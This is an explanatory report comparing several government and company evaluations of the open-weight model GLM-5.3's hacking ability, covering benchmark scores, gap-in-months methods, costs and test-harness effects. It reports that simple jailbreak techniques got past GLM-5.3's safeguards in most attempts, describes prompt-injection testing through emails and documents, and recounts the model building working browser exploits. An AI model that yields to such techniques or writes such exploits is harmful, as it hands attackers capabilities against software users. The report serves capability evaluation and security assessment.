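On September 17, 2026, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, as Fasano and colleagues also report, and put it about four months behind leading American models. CAISI sells no models, but as a US agency it is not neutral in the competition with China.

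"Four months behind" means that American companies had models of similar ability about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Four months before the mid-August announcement was mid-April, the month of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It does not mean that Z.ai needs four months to catch up with today's best American models.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how such a figure is calculated. CAISI dates that model's release to June 16, 2026, and found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about four months earlier, in February. In overall ability, which also includes mathematics, science and programming, the closest match was GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

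To find the match, CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance at a task, a model 100 points above it would succeed about 64% of the time, and a model 400 points above it about 91%.

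GLM-5.2's cyber score rests mainly on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles in which the solver has to break into a program to get a hidden string. CAISI's method also takes in results from two older benchmarks. These were the scores on the two current ones:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
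| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score nearly the same on ExploitBench, but on the puzzles GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 9 percentage points and GPT-5.5 by 31. A combined score averages over such differences, so a different mix of tasks could have matched GLM-5.2 with an older or a newer model.

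CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It used a compressed version, apparently the same one Z.ai offers its customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had little effect on performance. It tested the American models with their external filters switched off but their trained refusals still active, so the gap measures the difference in what the models can do without those filters. An attacker who could only use the public version of GPT-5.5, which has the filters on, may have found GLM-5.2 more useful.

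GLM-5.2's own safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a crime. GLM-5.3 accepted all 13 of Irregular's scenarios, which fits this pattern.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI also used software to refine attacks over many rounds, and these were more successful. GLM-5.2 withstood them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

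### The British estimate

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 itself and got a similar result. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The lower end comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing compiled programs and breaking encryption. A technically minded beginner could do 18 of them, while the hardest 8 require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, and AISI compared average success rates. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

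The upper end of the range comes from simulated network attacks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks to test on.

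DeepSeek's model falls outside the headline range. On "The Last Ones" it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for hacking even when new, so it trailed the leading American models on long attacks by more than seven months.

The evidence that the gap has narrowed is strongest for short tasks, where AISI puts it at 4 to 5 months, down from 6 to 10. One objection is that old tasks can become too easy to separate the best models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that no single set can fairly compare models from all periods. AISI chose its 70 tasks to compare new models with old ones. But it also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 20 times as much text allowed per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. This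 makes it less likely that easy tasks produced the four-month figure, although it does not show that the 2025 figure would have held under the same check.

The trend in general ability looks different. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*) and of four months for the period since January 2026. Open-weight models may have narrowed the gap in hacking while falling slightly further behind elsewhere, but the two organisations' tests are too different to confirm this.

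GLM-5.2 is also cheaper to run than Opus 4.6. AISI calculates that a full-length run on one of its networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore give GLM-5.2 about twice as many attempts, which would make up for some of its lower reliability.

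### Four months or six to seven

In October, Epoch AI published a larger estimate of GLM-5.3's gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, ranks it as the top open-weight model on an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

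Most of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate and CAISI's comes from the date each counts back from. Epoch AI counted back from October, when it published. CAISI's method counts back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, which would give four to five months on the same scores. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things. CAISI's measures how quickly Z.ai reached a level that American companies had already reached. Epoch AI's measures how old the best available open-weight model has become, so its figure grows by a month every month until someone releases a better one.

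Lyptus Research had earlier estimated the gap at 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. Lyptus measures the length of hacking tasks a model can handle by the hours a human expert would need, and found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, a model 5.7 months behind the leading model can handle tasks half as long, and one four months behind can handle tasks about 61% as long.

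Lyptus also found that a tester's settings can affect results more than several months of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Giving one model a much higher token limit than another could therefore erase a four-month gap or triple it.

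### What a gap in months leaves out

The best models improve in jumps, and a gap measured in months doesn't show the size of those jumps. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both date from April, but CAISI scored them 40.7% and 57.2%, respectively, on ExploitBench. An August model that matched either one would be "four months behind". GLM-5.3 is closer to GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index.

A gap can also be measured against the trend, but this gives odd results when one model is far above it. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, so the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level only around November. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview in August would have been four months behind it but three months ahead of the trend.

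Release dates are a poor guide to when companies finished their models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, tests it for three months and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in July and releases it in August. The releases are four months apart, but the Chinese company finished six months later. The gap looks smaller when American companies delay a release out of caution, and larger when Chinese companies do. Z.ai's safety delay had a small effect of this kind. The German website KIberblick, in another article titled *GLM-5.3*, reports that the weights became public on August 28, and counting from then adds two weeks to the gap.

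GLM-5.3 also shows that a model's release date is a poor guide to how fast it was developed. Z.ai built it on GLM-5.2's base model and announced it only two months after releasing GLM-5.2. A company with a strong base model can apparently do much to catch up in hacking ability without repeating the most expensive stage of training.

One name can also cover several versions of a model. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the launch and found it did better than the earlier one, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Pairing its scores with the original launch date makes American models look about a month further ahead than they were.

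These comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally, so the American laboratories' lead is probably longer than the published gap. Mythos Preview is a borderline case because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Including it makes sense for measuring how far American research has got, but less sense for estimating how much time defenders have to prepare. A company outside Anthropic's programme could not use the model to find its own flaws, so its head start began only when it could buy a comparable one.

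Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it was 36 points behind. Contamination, where a model has seen test material in training, could explain the difference, but so could the different work the two tests involve. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are also public, and if GLM-5.2 had seen more of their material in training than its rivals had, its true cyber gap would be longer than four months.

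Finally, the exploits GLM-5.3 can write would be just as dangerous if the best American model were a year ahead, because an attacker needs only enough ability for the job. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How GPT-6 Astra can be so far ahead

CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap places GLM-5.3 near the American models of April. The gap looks larger in Irregular's results, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios and GPT-6 Astra, in a separate assessment, completed 9 of 10. This is largely because CAISI's figure does not measure the gap to Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. Irregular's results therefore compare roughly an April level of ability with a September one. American models improved quickly in between, with the top score on Epoch AI's index rising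 from 165 to 171.

Long attacks magnify differences in skill. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2. In the earlier ten-step example, that lead would raise the chance of success at each step from 80% to about 93%, and the chance of completing the attack from about 11% to about 47%.

The same thing happened in a real test. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones" and found that it reached step 17 on average, about 60% as far as the most capable American models, which reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in only one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

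GLM-5.3 may also be further behind in this kind of work than in what CAISI mostly measures. Neither ExploitBench nor CTF-Archive requires a model to cross a network. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2's gap grew from four months on short tasks to nearly seven on simulated networks. Z.ai has since trained GLM-5.3 specifically on longer work, so its gap on such work may be smaller.

Irregular could test whether CAISI's four-month estimate holds for long attacks by running GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the 13 scenarios it gave GLM-5.3, with the same number of attempts. If they also completed about three, the estimate would hold. If they completed seven or eight, GLM-5.3 would be further behind at attacking networks than CAISI estimated.

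## Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3's exploits and safeguards

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic published a study of GLM-5.3 by its Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The model built working exploits almost as often as Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts. Fasano and colleagues, who wrote the study, conclude that these lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors.

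### 50 exploits against 56

Anthropic used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the V8 JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, a summary of the study that the Argentine web hosting company Donweb published. The 410 attempts amount to ten per vulnerability if Anthropic used the whole set.

A complete exploit on this benchmark runs code of the attacker's choosing, which earns the last of the 16 points. Cheng and colleagues compare this level of control to taking over a browser tab. An attacker would usually need another flaw to control the rest of the computer.

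Z.ai's own score did not show how often GLM-5.3 escaped V8's sandbox. Anthropic's count of complete exploits gives a minimum, because a complete exploit has to escape the sandbox. In May, Lee and Brumley found that GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, did not escape it on any of the 41 vulnerabilities.

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of attempts by each model, the standard error of the difference is

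√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 410 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 2.3 percentage points, assuming the attempts were independent. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least as large as the observed one more than half the time, so the test doesn't establish that either model is better. They may still differ substantially, since a 6-point lead would mean that Mythos Preview succeeds about 1.5 times as often as GLM-5.3.

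### Why repeated attempts add less evidence

The attempts were probably not independent, because some vulnerabilities are much easier to exploit than others. In their main test, Lee and Brumley gave Mythos Preview three attempts at each of 41 vulnerabilities. It built complete exploits for 18, typically in two of the three attempts, and never succeeded on the other 23. Once the model has exploited a vulnerability, a second success on it is likely, so the second adds less information than the first about how the model would do on other vulnerabilities.

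Statisticians can allow for this by multiplying the variance, the square of the standard error, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of attempts per vulnerability. The quantity ρ measures how alike the results on one vulnerability are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten attempts at each:

| ρ | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 points |
| 0.2 | 3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 points |
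| 1 | 7.4 points |

Mythos Preview's results in May suggest a ρ of roughly 0.5, which would make the standard error nearly four times the difference between the models. This may overstate the uncertainty, because both models worked on the same vulnerabilities. If they tended to succeed on the same ones, the choice of vulnerabilities affected both scores similarly, and its effect on the difference partly cancels out. Calculating the right figure would require both models' results for each vulnerability.

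Those results would also show how many different vulnerabilities GLM-5.3 can exploit. A total of 50 successes could come from exploiting five vulnerabilities in all ten attempts each, or 25 vulnerabilities in two of ten attempts each. The second pattern would be more useful to an attacker who can retry.

### Mythos Preview's lower score

Mythos Preview did better in Lee and Brumley's test than in Anthropic's study, where it succeeded in 13.7% of attempts. Its median of two successes in three attempts on 18 vulnerabilities means it succeeded in at least 28 of 123 attempts, or 23%. So large a drop on the same tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, so the conditions or the scoring probably changed.

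Anthropic may have allowed less time, for example. In May, Mythos Preview usually needed between 110 and 200 turns to complete an exploit, so a limit well below the 300 turns it was allowed then would have cut off some of its successes. Such a limit could make GLM-5.3 look closer to Mythos Preview than it is, because GLM-5.3 gained less from extra time than Mythos 5 did in Z.ai's ExploitGym results. Alternatively, Anthropic may have counted only exploits that used the intended vulnerability, which would affect the comparison differently.

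Contamination is another possible source of error. Lee and Brumley released the benchmark's code in May, along with transcripts of the publicly available models' attempts. Mythos Preview already existed by then, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three months later and could have trained it on that material. There is no evidence that Z.ai did so, and the transcripts would have contained very few complete exploits.

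A second test reduces this concern a little because it used an internal Anthropic benchmark. On 100 randomly chosen tasks based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's bug-finding service, GLM-5.3 gained full control of what the program did next in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Donweb reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The two leading models ranked in the same order on ExploitBench, but if each model had one attempt per task, their scores here represent only four and six successes. The vulnerabilities behind the internal benchmark's tasks may also be public.

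### An older Anthropic model

The September study compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model that was almost six months old. Anthropic had announced it on April 7, 2026, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Z.ai's August table used the newer Mythos 5, which had a clear lead over GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, as Baptista and Chen reported. GLM-5.3 can be close to Mythos Preview and still be well behind Mythos 5.

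The near tie also fits CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American models, and came sooner than Anthropic had expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about three months after that prediction.

### Demonstrations on real software

Anthropic also had a human expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model produced a working attack on a popular browser. The attack could read files on a visitor's computer and used several previously unknown flaws, which Anthropic says it reported to the browser's developer.

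In another demonstration, a reliable attack on Chrome cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3…* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder, attributes the attack to GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller and more widely downloaded version. According to Donweb, the flaw was already public, so the attack would mainly endanger people who had not updated their browsers.

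These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. The expert's judgement may have mattered a great deal even in under an hour of work. The $20.40 price is also a poor guide to what an attacker would usually pay, because it may not include failed attempts. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits with GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000 each, about 50 times as much.

### Getting past the safeguards

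In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

When asked directly, GLM-5.3 normally refuses more than 90% of the requests in standard public collections of harmful prompts, according to Donweb's figures. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests, and called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The Anthropic study found that a little effort is usually enough to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Even at the lowest success rate, 64%, three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time (1 − 0.36³).

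These percentages measure how often the model cooperated, not how often an attack worked. Donweb reports that The Decoder pointed out that the simulation did not run any code. A cooperative model can still fail, as GLM-5.3 did in about 88% of its ExploitBench attempts.

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3's weights can remove its safeguards, as Axios noted of open-weight models in June. A refusal test therefore measures how much the released model hinders casual misuse, but not what a determined attacker could do with it.

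This complicates Anthropic's conclusion, in which Fasano and colleagues attribute the added danger to lax safeguards. Stricter refusals in the same downloadable model would have done little to stop a skilled group, though they would have helped more against people who use the model unmodified. For skilled attackers, the decision to release the weights matters more than how strictly the model refuses.

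The comparison with Claude is limited in a similar way, because Claude's safeguards include filters as well as trained refusals. It is good evidence about which product is easier to misuse, but weaker evidence that Anthropic trains its models to refuse more reliably.

Claude's safeguards might still be possible to get past even if every attempt in a test fails. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which is 6% for 50 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000. The finding also covers only the techniques Anthropic tried, and an attacker who specialises in its models might use others.

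### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it favours restricting access to models with strong hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. A study showing that an open-weight rival is dangerous helps Anthropic's business and supports its case for restricted access.

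Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued in July that highly capable open-weight models undermine the business model of leading American AI companies. At the time, the open-weight model causing concern was Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lawfare also repeated a claim that those companies or their allies lobby for a ban on such models every three to five months. The claim came from an anonymous source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration, and it is not specifically about Anthropic.

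Because of this interest, the safeguard result needs outside confirmation more than the exploit result does. Reporting that a free Chinese model nearly matches Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's warnings, but it is also good publicity for Z.ai. The safeguard result has no such drawback for Anthropic, which chose the techniques, ran them and came out ahead.

Outsiders can check much of the work on GLM-5.3 because its weights and ExploitBench are public, but they cannot freely check the figure for Mythos Preview. For the May results, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself but gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the scores. A similar check of the September runs would help explain why Mythos Preview did worse.

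CAISI, which sells no models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model 12 days before Anthropic published its assessment. The ranking is independent evidence for Anthropic's view that the model is unusually capable. It cannot confirm the specific counts or bypass rates that Anthropic published later, although Le Fil IA writes that CAISI confirms Anthropic's conclusions.

Irregular's later results also agree with Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 set Irregular's record for open-weight models and refused none of the 13 attack scenarios, according to Pogorelec. This evidence is less independent than CAISI's assessment because Anthropic is one of Irregular's customers. It also concerns different behaviour, since Irregular counted completed attacks and did not try to measure how well refusals withstand pressure. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no model to sell, has also tested GLM-5.3,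 providing another check.

Anthropic's record on Mythos Preview gives its warnings some credibility. In June, Epoch AI examined whether the company had exaggerated that model's abilities. It found that 21 notable organisations had recorded 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model did not find entirely new classes of vulnerabilities. Other models and greater attention to security could explain part of the rise, but it would be surprising if Mythos Preview had contributed little.

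Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's capabilities can benefit defenders. A criminal could use a browser flaw the model finds to steal files, or a developer could repair it first. The tests measure what the model can do, but not whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

### Lambert's criticism

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who had called the spread of such capabilities inevitable, accepts that GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold associated with Mythos Preview but disputes what people infer from that. On October 6, a week after Anthropic's study, he wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed in the more than a month since Z.ai released the weights. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

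According to Donweb, Lambert also argued that most publicly known attacks involving AI have been linked to closed models rather than open-weight ones. Misuse of open-weight models is much harder to observe, which biases this comparison in their favour. A little over a month is also a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for investigators to trace an attack to it.

Lambert (2026) partly revised his view at the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive period in which companies would have to change how they work with software. He stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert.

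Part of Lambert's argument still holds after that revision. He points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. He gives the example of Epoch AI's work with GLM-5.3, in which a malicious website could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. Anthropic's tests measure a step that used to require rare expertise. Making that step easier removes an important obstacle, but others remain.

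The October disclosures do not settle the disagreement. Defenders find and disclose many flaws before anyone uses them in an attack, and both attackers and defenders can use closed models to look for them. Lambert regards the warnings about open-weight models as a falsifiable prediction that these models will cause substantial new harm. Testing it would require evidence of successful attacks and an estimate of how many would have happened without GLM-5.3.

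## Japan's assessment and how test settings changed the score

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench twice. In the first test, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. After the institute corrected some settings in its harness, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34. The institute published the study on October 30, 2026, and these figures come from a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

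The study revisited the institute's report of October 2, published four weeks earlier, which had compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and concluded that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.2 had averaged 2.80 points and Opus 4.8 5.22. The conclusion was fair for GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights about five weeks before that report. The institute knew of reports that the newer model was better at attacks, and decided to measure it the same way.

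### Why the first score was so low

The institute generally gave each model one attempt at each of the 41 tasks, with up to 300 exchanges per attempt. In ExploitBench, the model itself must submit its code to the grading tool, and it scores zero if it never does, however good the code is.

In the first run, GLM-5.3 scored points on nine tasks, while GLM-5.2 scored on 37. The institute's researchers found from the records that GLM-5.3 had never used the grading tool in the 32 tasks where it scored no points, and had made 19 submissions in total. The records also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges.

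The institute then corrected how the harness handled the model's reasoning and ran both GLM models again. It made all the corrections at once, so their separate effects are unknown. In the rerun, GLM-5.3 made 181 submissions, with at least one for every task.

Refusal is an unlikely explanation for the missing submissions, because GLM-5.3 submitted code for all of the same tasks once the harness worked properly.

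The missing submissions probably do not explain the whole difference either. GLM-5.3's average of 0.61 over 41 tasks comes to 25 points, all from the nine tasks in which it submitted something. It averaged about 2.8 points on those nine, far below its later average of 8.34. Unless those tasks were unusually hard, the faulty settings also made the model's work worse or made it stop too early.

The same corrections raised GLM-5.2's average only from 2.80 to 3.37, and with one attempt per task, some of that increase could be luck. The two models share a base model and a developer, yet a harness that had worked tolerably for GLM-5.2 almost disabled GLM-5.3. Testers often keep their settings fixed so that results stay comparable over time. Here, doing so would have led testers to conclude that the newer GLM-5.3 was much worse than GLM-5.2 at building exploits.

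Lee and Brumley had already found that automatic reminders helped one model on this benchmark and hurt another. The Japanese case is more extreme, and easier to diagnose because the model often submitted nothing. The institute also had a reason to look for a fault, since its score contradicted what others had reported. If a fault had lowered the average only from 8 to 6, the score would have looked plausible and the fault might have gone unnoticed.

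Testers who correct a test after a surprising result may keep adjusting it until they get the number they expected. Two things make this less of a worry here. The lack of submissions was a fault visible in the records, whatever the right score was. The institute also retested GLM-5.2 with the new settings, and the model scored 3.37, very close to the 21.4%, or about 3.4 points, that CAISI had measured in July.

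### What GLM-5.3 achieved in the corrected run

ExploitBench's levels run from 5, where the submitted code only reaches the flawed part of the V8 engine, to 1, where it takes control of what the program does next.

| Model | Average before corrections | Average after corrections | Tasks at level 3 or above | Tasks at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 31 of 41 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | apparently not rerun | 19 of 41 | 1 |
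| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 5 of 41 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 ran code of its own choosing in seven of its eight level 1 results. In the eighth, it controlled which instruction the program would execute next. The institute stresses that the grading tool ran the submitted code and checked what it did, so these were working exploits, not just descriptions of an attack.

The difference from GLM-5.2 is hard to explain by luck. Two equally capable models would produce this result only one time in 256. The same calculation gives one in eight for the three scenarios that separate the two models in Irregular's tests.

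The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less certain. The institute published the same 5.22 score for it on October 2, so it seems to have reused that score instead of running the model again. Opus 4.8 might have scored higher with settings chosen to suit it. CAISI gave it 38.1%, or about 6.1 points, which is still well below GLM-5.3's average. But Opus 4.8 is not the strongest closed model, and Mythos 5 scored well above GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own results.

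The number of complete exploits better shows where GLM-5.3 stands. It produced seven, while Kimi K3 produced none and the best closed models averaged 20 in the July tests by UK AISI / CAISI. The testers used different settings, and the Japanese institute allowed only one attempt, so the gap to the closed models could be somewhat smaller than it looks.

GLM-5.3 took complete or nearly complete control in a fifth of the 41 tasks and usually got partway in the rest. It scored 342 points, an average of 8.34 per task. Seven complete exploits earned 112 of those points, and the eighth level 1 task added at most 15. The other 33 tasks earned roughly 215, or about 6.5 each, which is about what a model gets for triggering a flaw and gaining partial control of memory inside the sandbox.

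The Japanese results also give some independent support to Anthropic's count of 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts. At that rate, one attempt at each of the 41 tasks would produce five on average, and the difference between that and Japan's seven could easily be due to chance. Each of the seven successes was on a different flaw, which suggests that the model's ability is not limited to a few easy cases.

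### What the attempts cost

The institute estimates that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost $679.28, or about $16.57 per task. The recorded running time was 74 hours and 28 minutes, a little under two hours per task. The model ran its own code in seven tasks, so the estimated cost per complete exploit was about $97, including the cost of the failures.

On the 40 tasks for which the institute could compare all three models, GLM-5.3 processed an average of 11.32 million tokens before it first reached level 5, more than either of the others. Because its price was low, the estimated cost of reaching that level was $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

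According to TokenFeed's *AI can now write browser exploits*, the benchmark creators' runs cost about $36,428 for 122 attempts with Claude Mythos Preview (about $299 each) and $3,075 for 123 attempts with GPT-5.5 (about $25 each). Mythos Preview built at least 28 complete exploits, at an average of at most about $1,300 each. On these figures GLM-5.3 is much cheaper per success, although Mythos Preview could exploit flaws that GLM-5.3 may not be able to at any price. TokenFeed is a secondary source, and the harnesses and prices differed, so the comparison shows only that the difference is large.

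All these estimates use the prices developers charge for access. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers pays for hardware and electricity instead, which could cost more or less depending on how heavily they use the model.

### Three averages for the same model

Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute have all published an ExploitBench average for GLM-5.3. Here they are with each tester's figure for GLM-5.2, converted to the 16-point scale where necessary:

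| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | How the tester scored GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | about 9.8 | 3.4 | Best of three attempts |
| Z.ai | about 8.70 | 3.9 | Anything achieved in any of three rounds |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.34 | 3.37 | One attempt |

The number of attempts matters because a model's results on the same task vary. Suppose a model scores 5 points half the time and 11 points half the time. With one attempt per task, it averages 8. If the best of three attempts counts, it scores 11 unless all three attempts score 5, which happens one time in eight. Its average then rises to 10.25, even though the model is the same.

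CAISI's figure is about 1.5 points above Japan's, so the extra attempts could explain the whole difference. But CAISI has also used reminders during the task, which may have kept the model working and contributed to the difference.

Z.ai's scoring rule is at least as generous as CAISI's. If a model achieves one thing in the first round and something else in the third, Z.ai counts both, while a best-of-three rule counts only the better round. Yet Z.ai's average is more than a point lower than CAISI's, so CAISI's harness probably helped the model perform better than Z.ai's did. Japan's result is only 0.36 points below Z.ai's despite its stricter rule, which suggests that the corrected Japanese harness also worked well.

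These averages support Z.ai's published score. A developer has an incentive to present its model favourably, but one government tester with a similar scoring rule got a higher number, and another got nearly the same number with a third of the attempts. The testers also agree that GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. The averages cannot be used to rank the three testers' findings, and the difference between 8.34 and 9.8 is not evidence that the model changed.

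The testers would have to publish every attempt for the results to be properly comparable. Anyone could then calculate a one-attempt average and a best-of-three average from the same runs, and see how much of the difference could be due to the harness rather than the number of attempts.

### What a high or low score leaves open

The institute tested V8 outside a browser. Browsers have protections beyond V8's own, including a second sandbox that confines the process running V8. The institute points out that taking control in its test environment does not by itself mean getting past those protections or controlling the operating system.

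All 41 flaws were also already known, so the scores provide no evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new ones. The model may have remembered some solutions from training instead of working them out. Those exploits would still work against someone who has not updated their browser, but if the model relied on memory, its scores are a much less reliable guide to what it could do with a flaw made public after its training.

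The grading tool also does not record whether the submitted code used the intended flaw. To find out, someone has to compare the task, the code and the record of the run.

Low scores need at least as much caution. The institute notes that users of an open-weight model, including attackers, can freely change the information and tools they give it and how they try it, so a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another. The institute's first run, for example, did not reveal an ability that produced eight level 1 results on the same tasks. A single attempt may also not show an ability, just by chance.

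Defenders can also improve results by changing the set-up. In November, the Japanese telecommunications company NTT announced a system for finding vulnerabilities without sending source code to an outside AI service. It combined several open-weight models with an analysis guide based on vulnerability research, and the success rate rose from 48% to 63%, according to 日本時事新聞's *NTT、ソースコードを外に出さず脆弱性を探すAI技術 解析の成功率48％を63％に* (2026). NTT's system finds flaws, so the same gain can't be assumed for exploits. But the result shows that a model's score is often well below what people with some expertise can get from it.

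### Deciding which flaws to patch first

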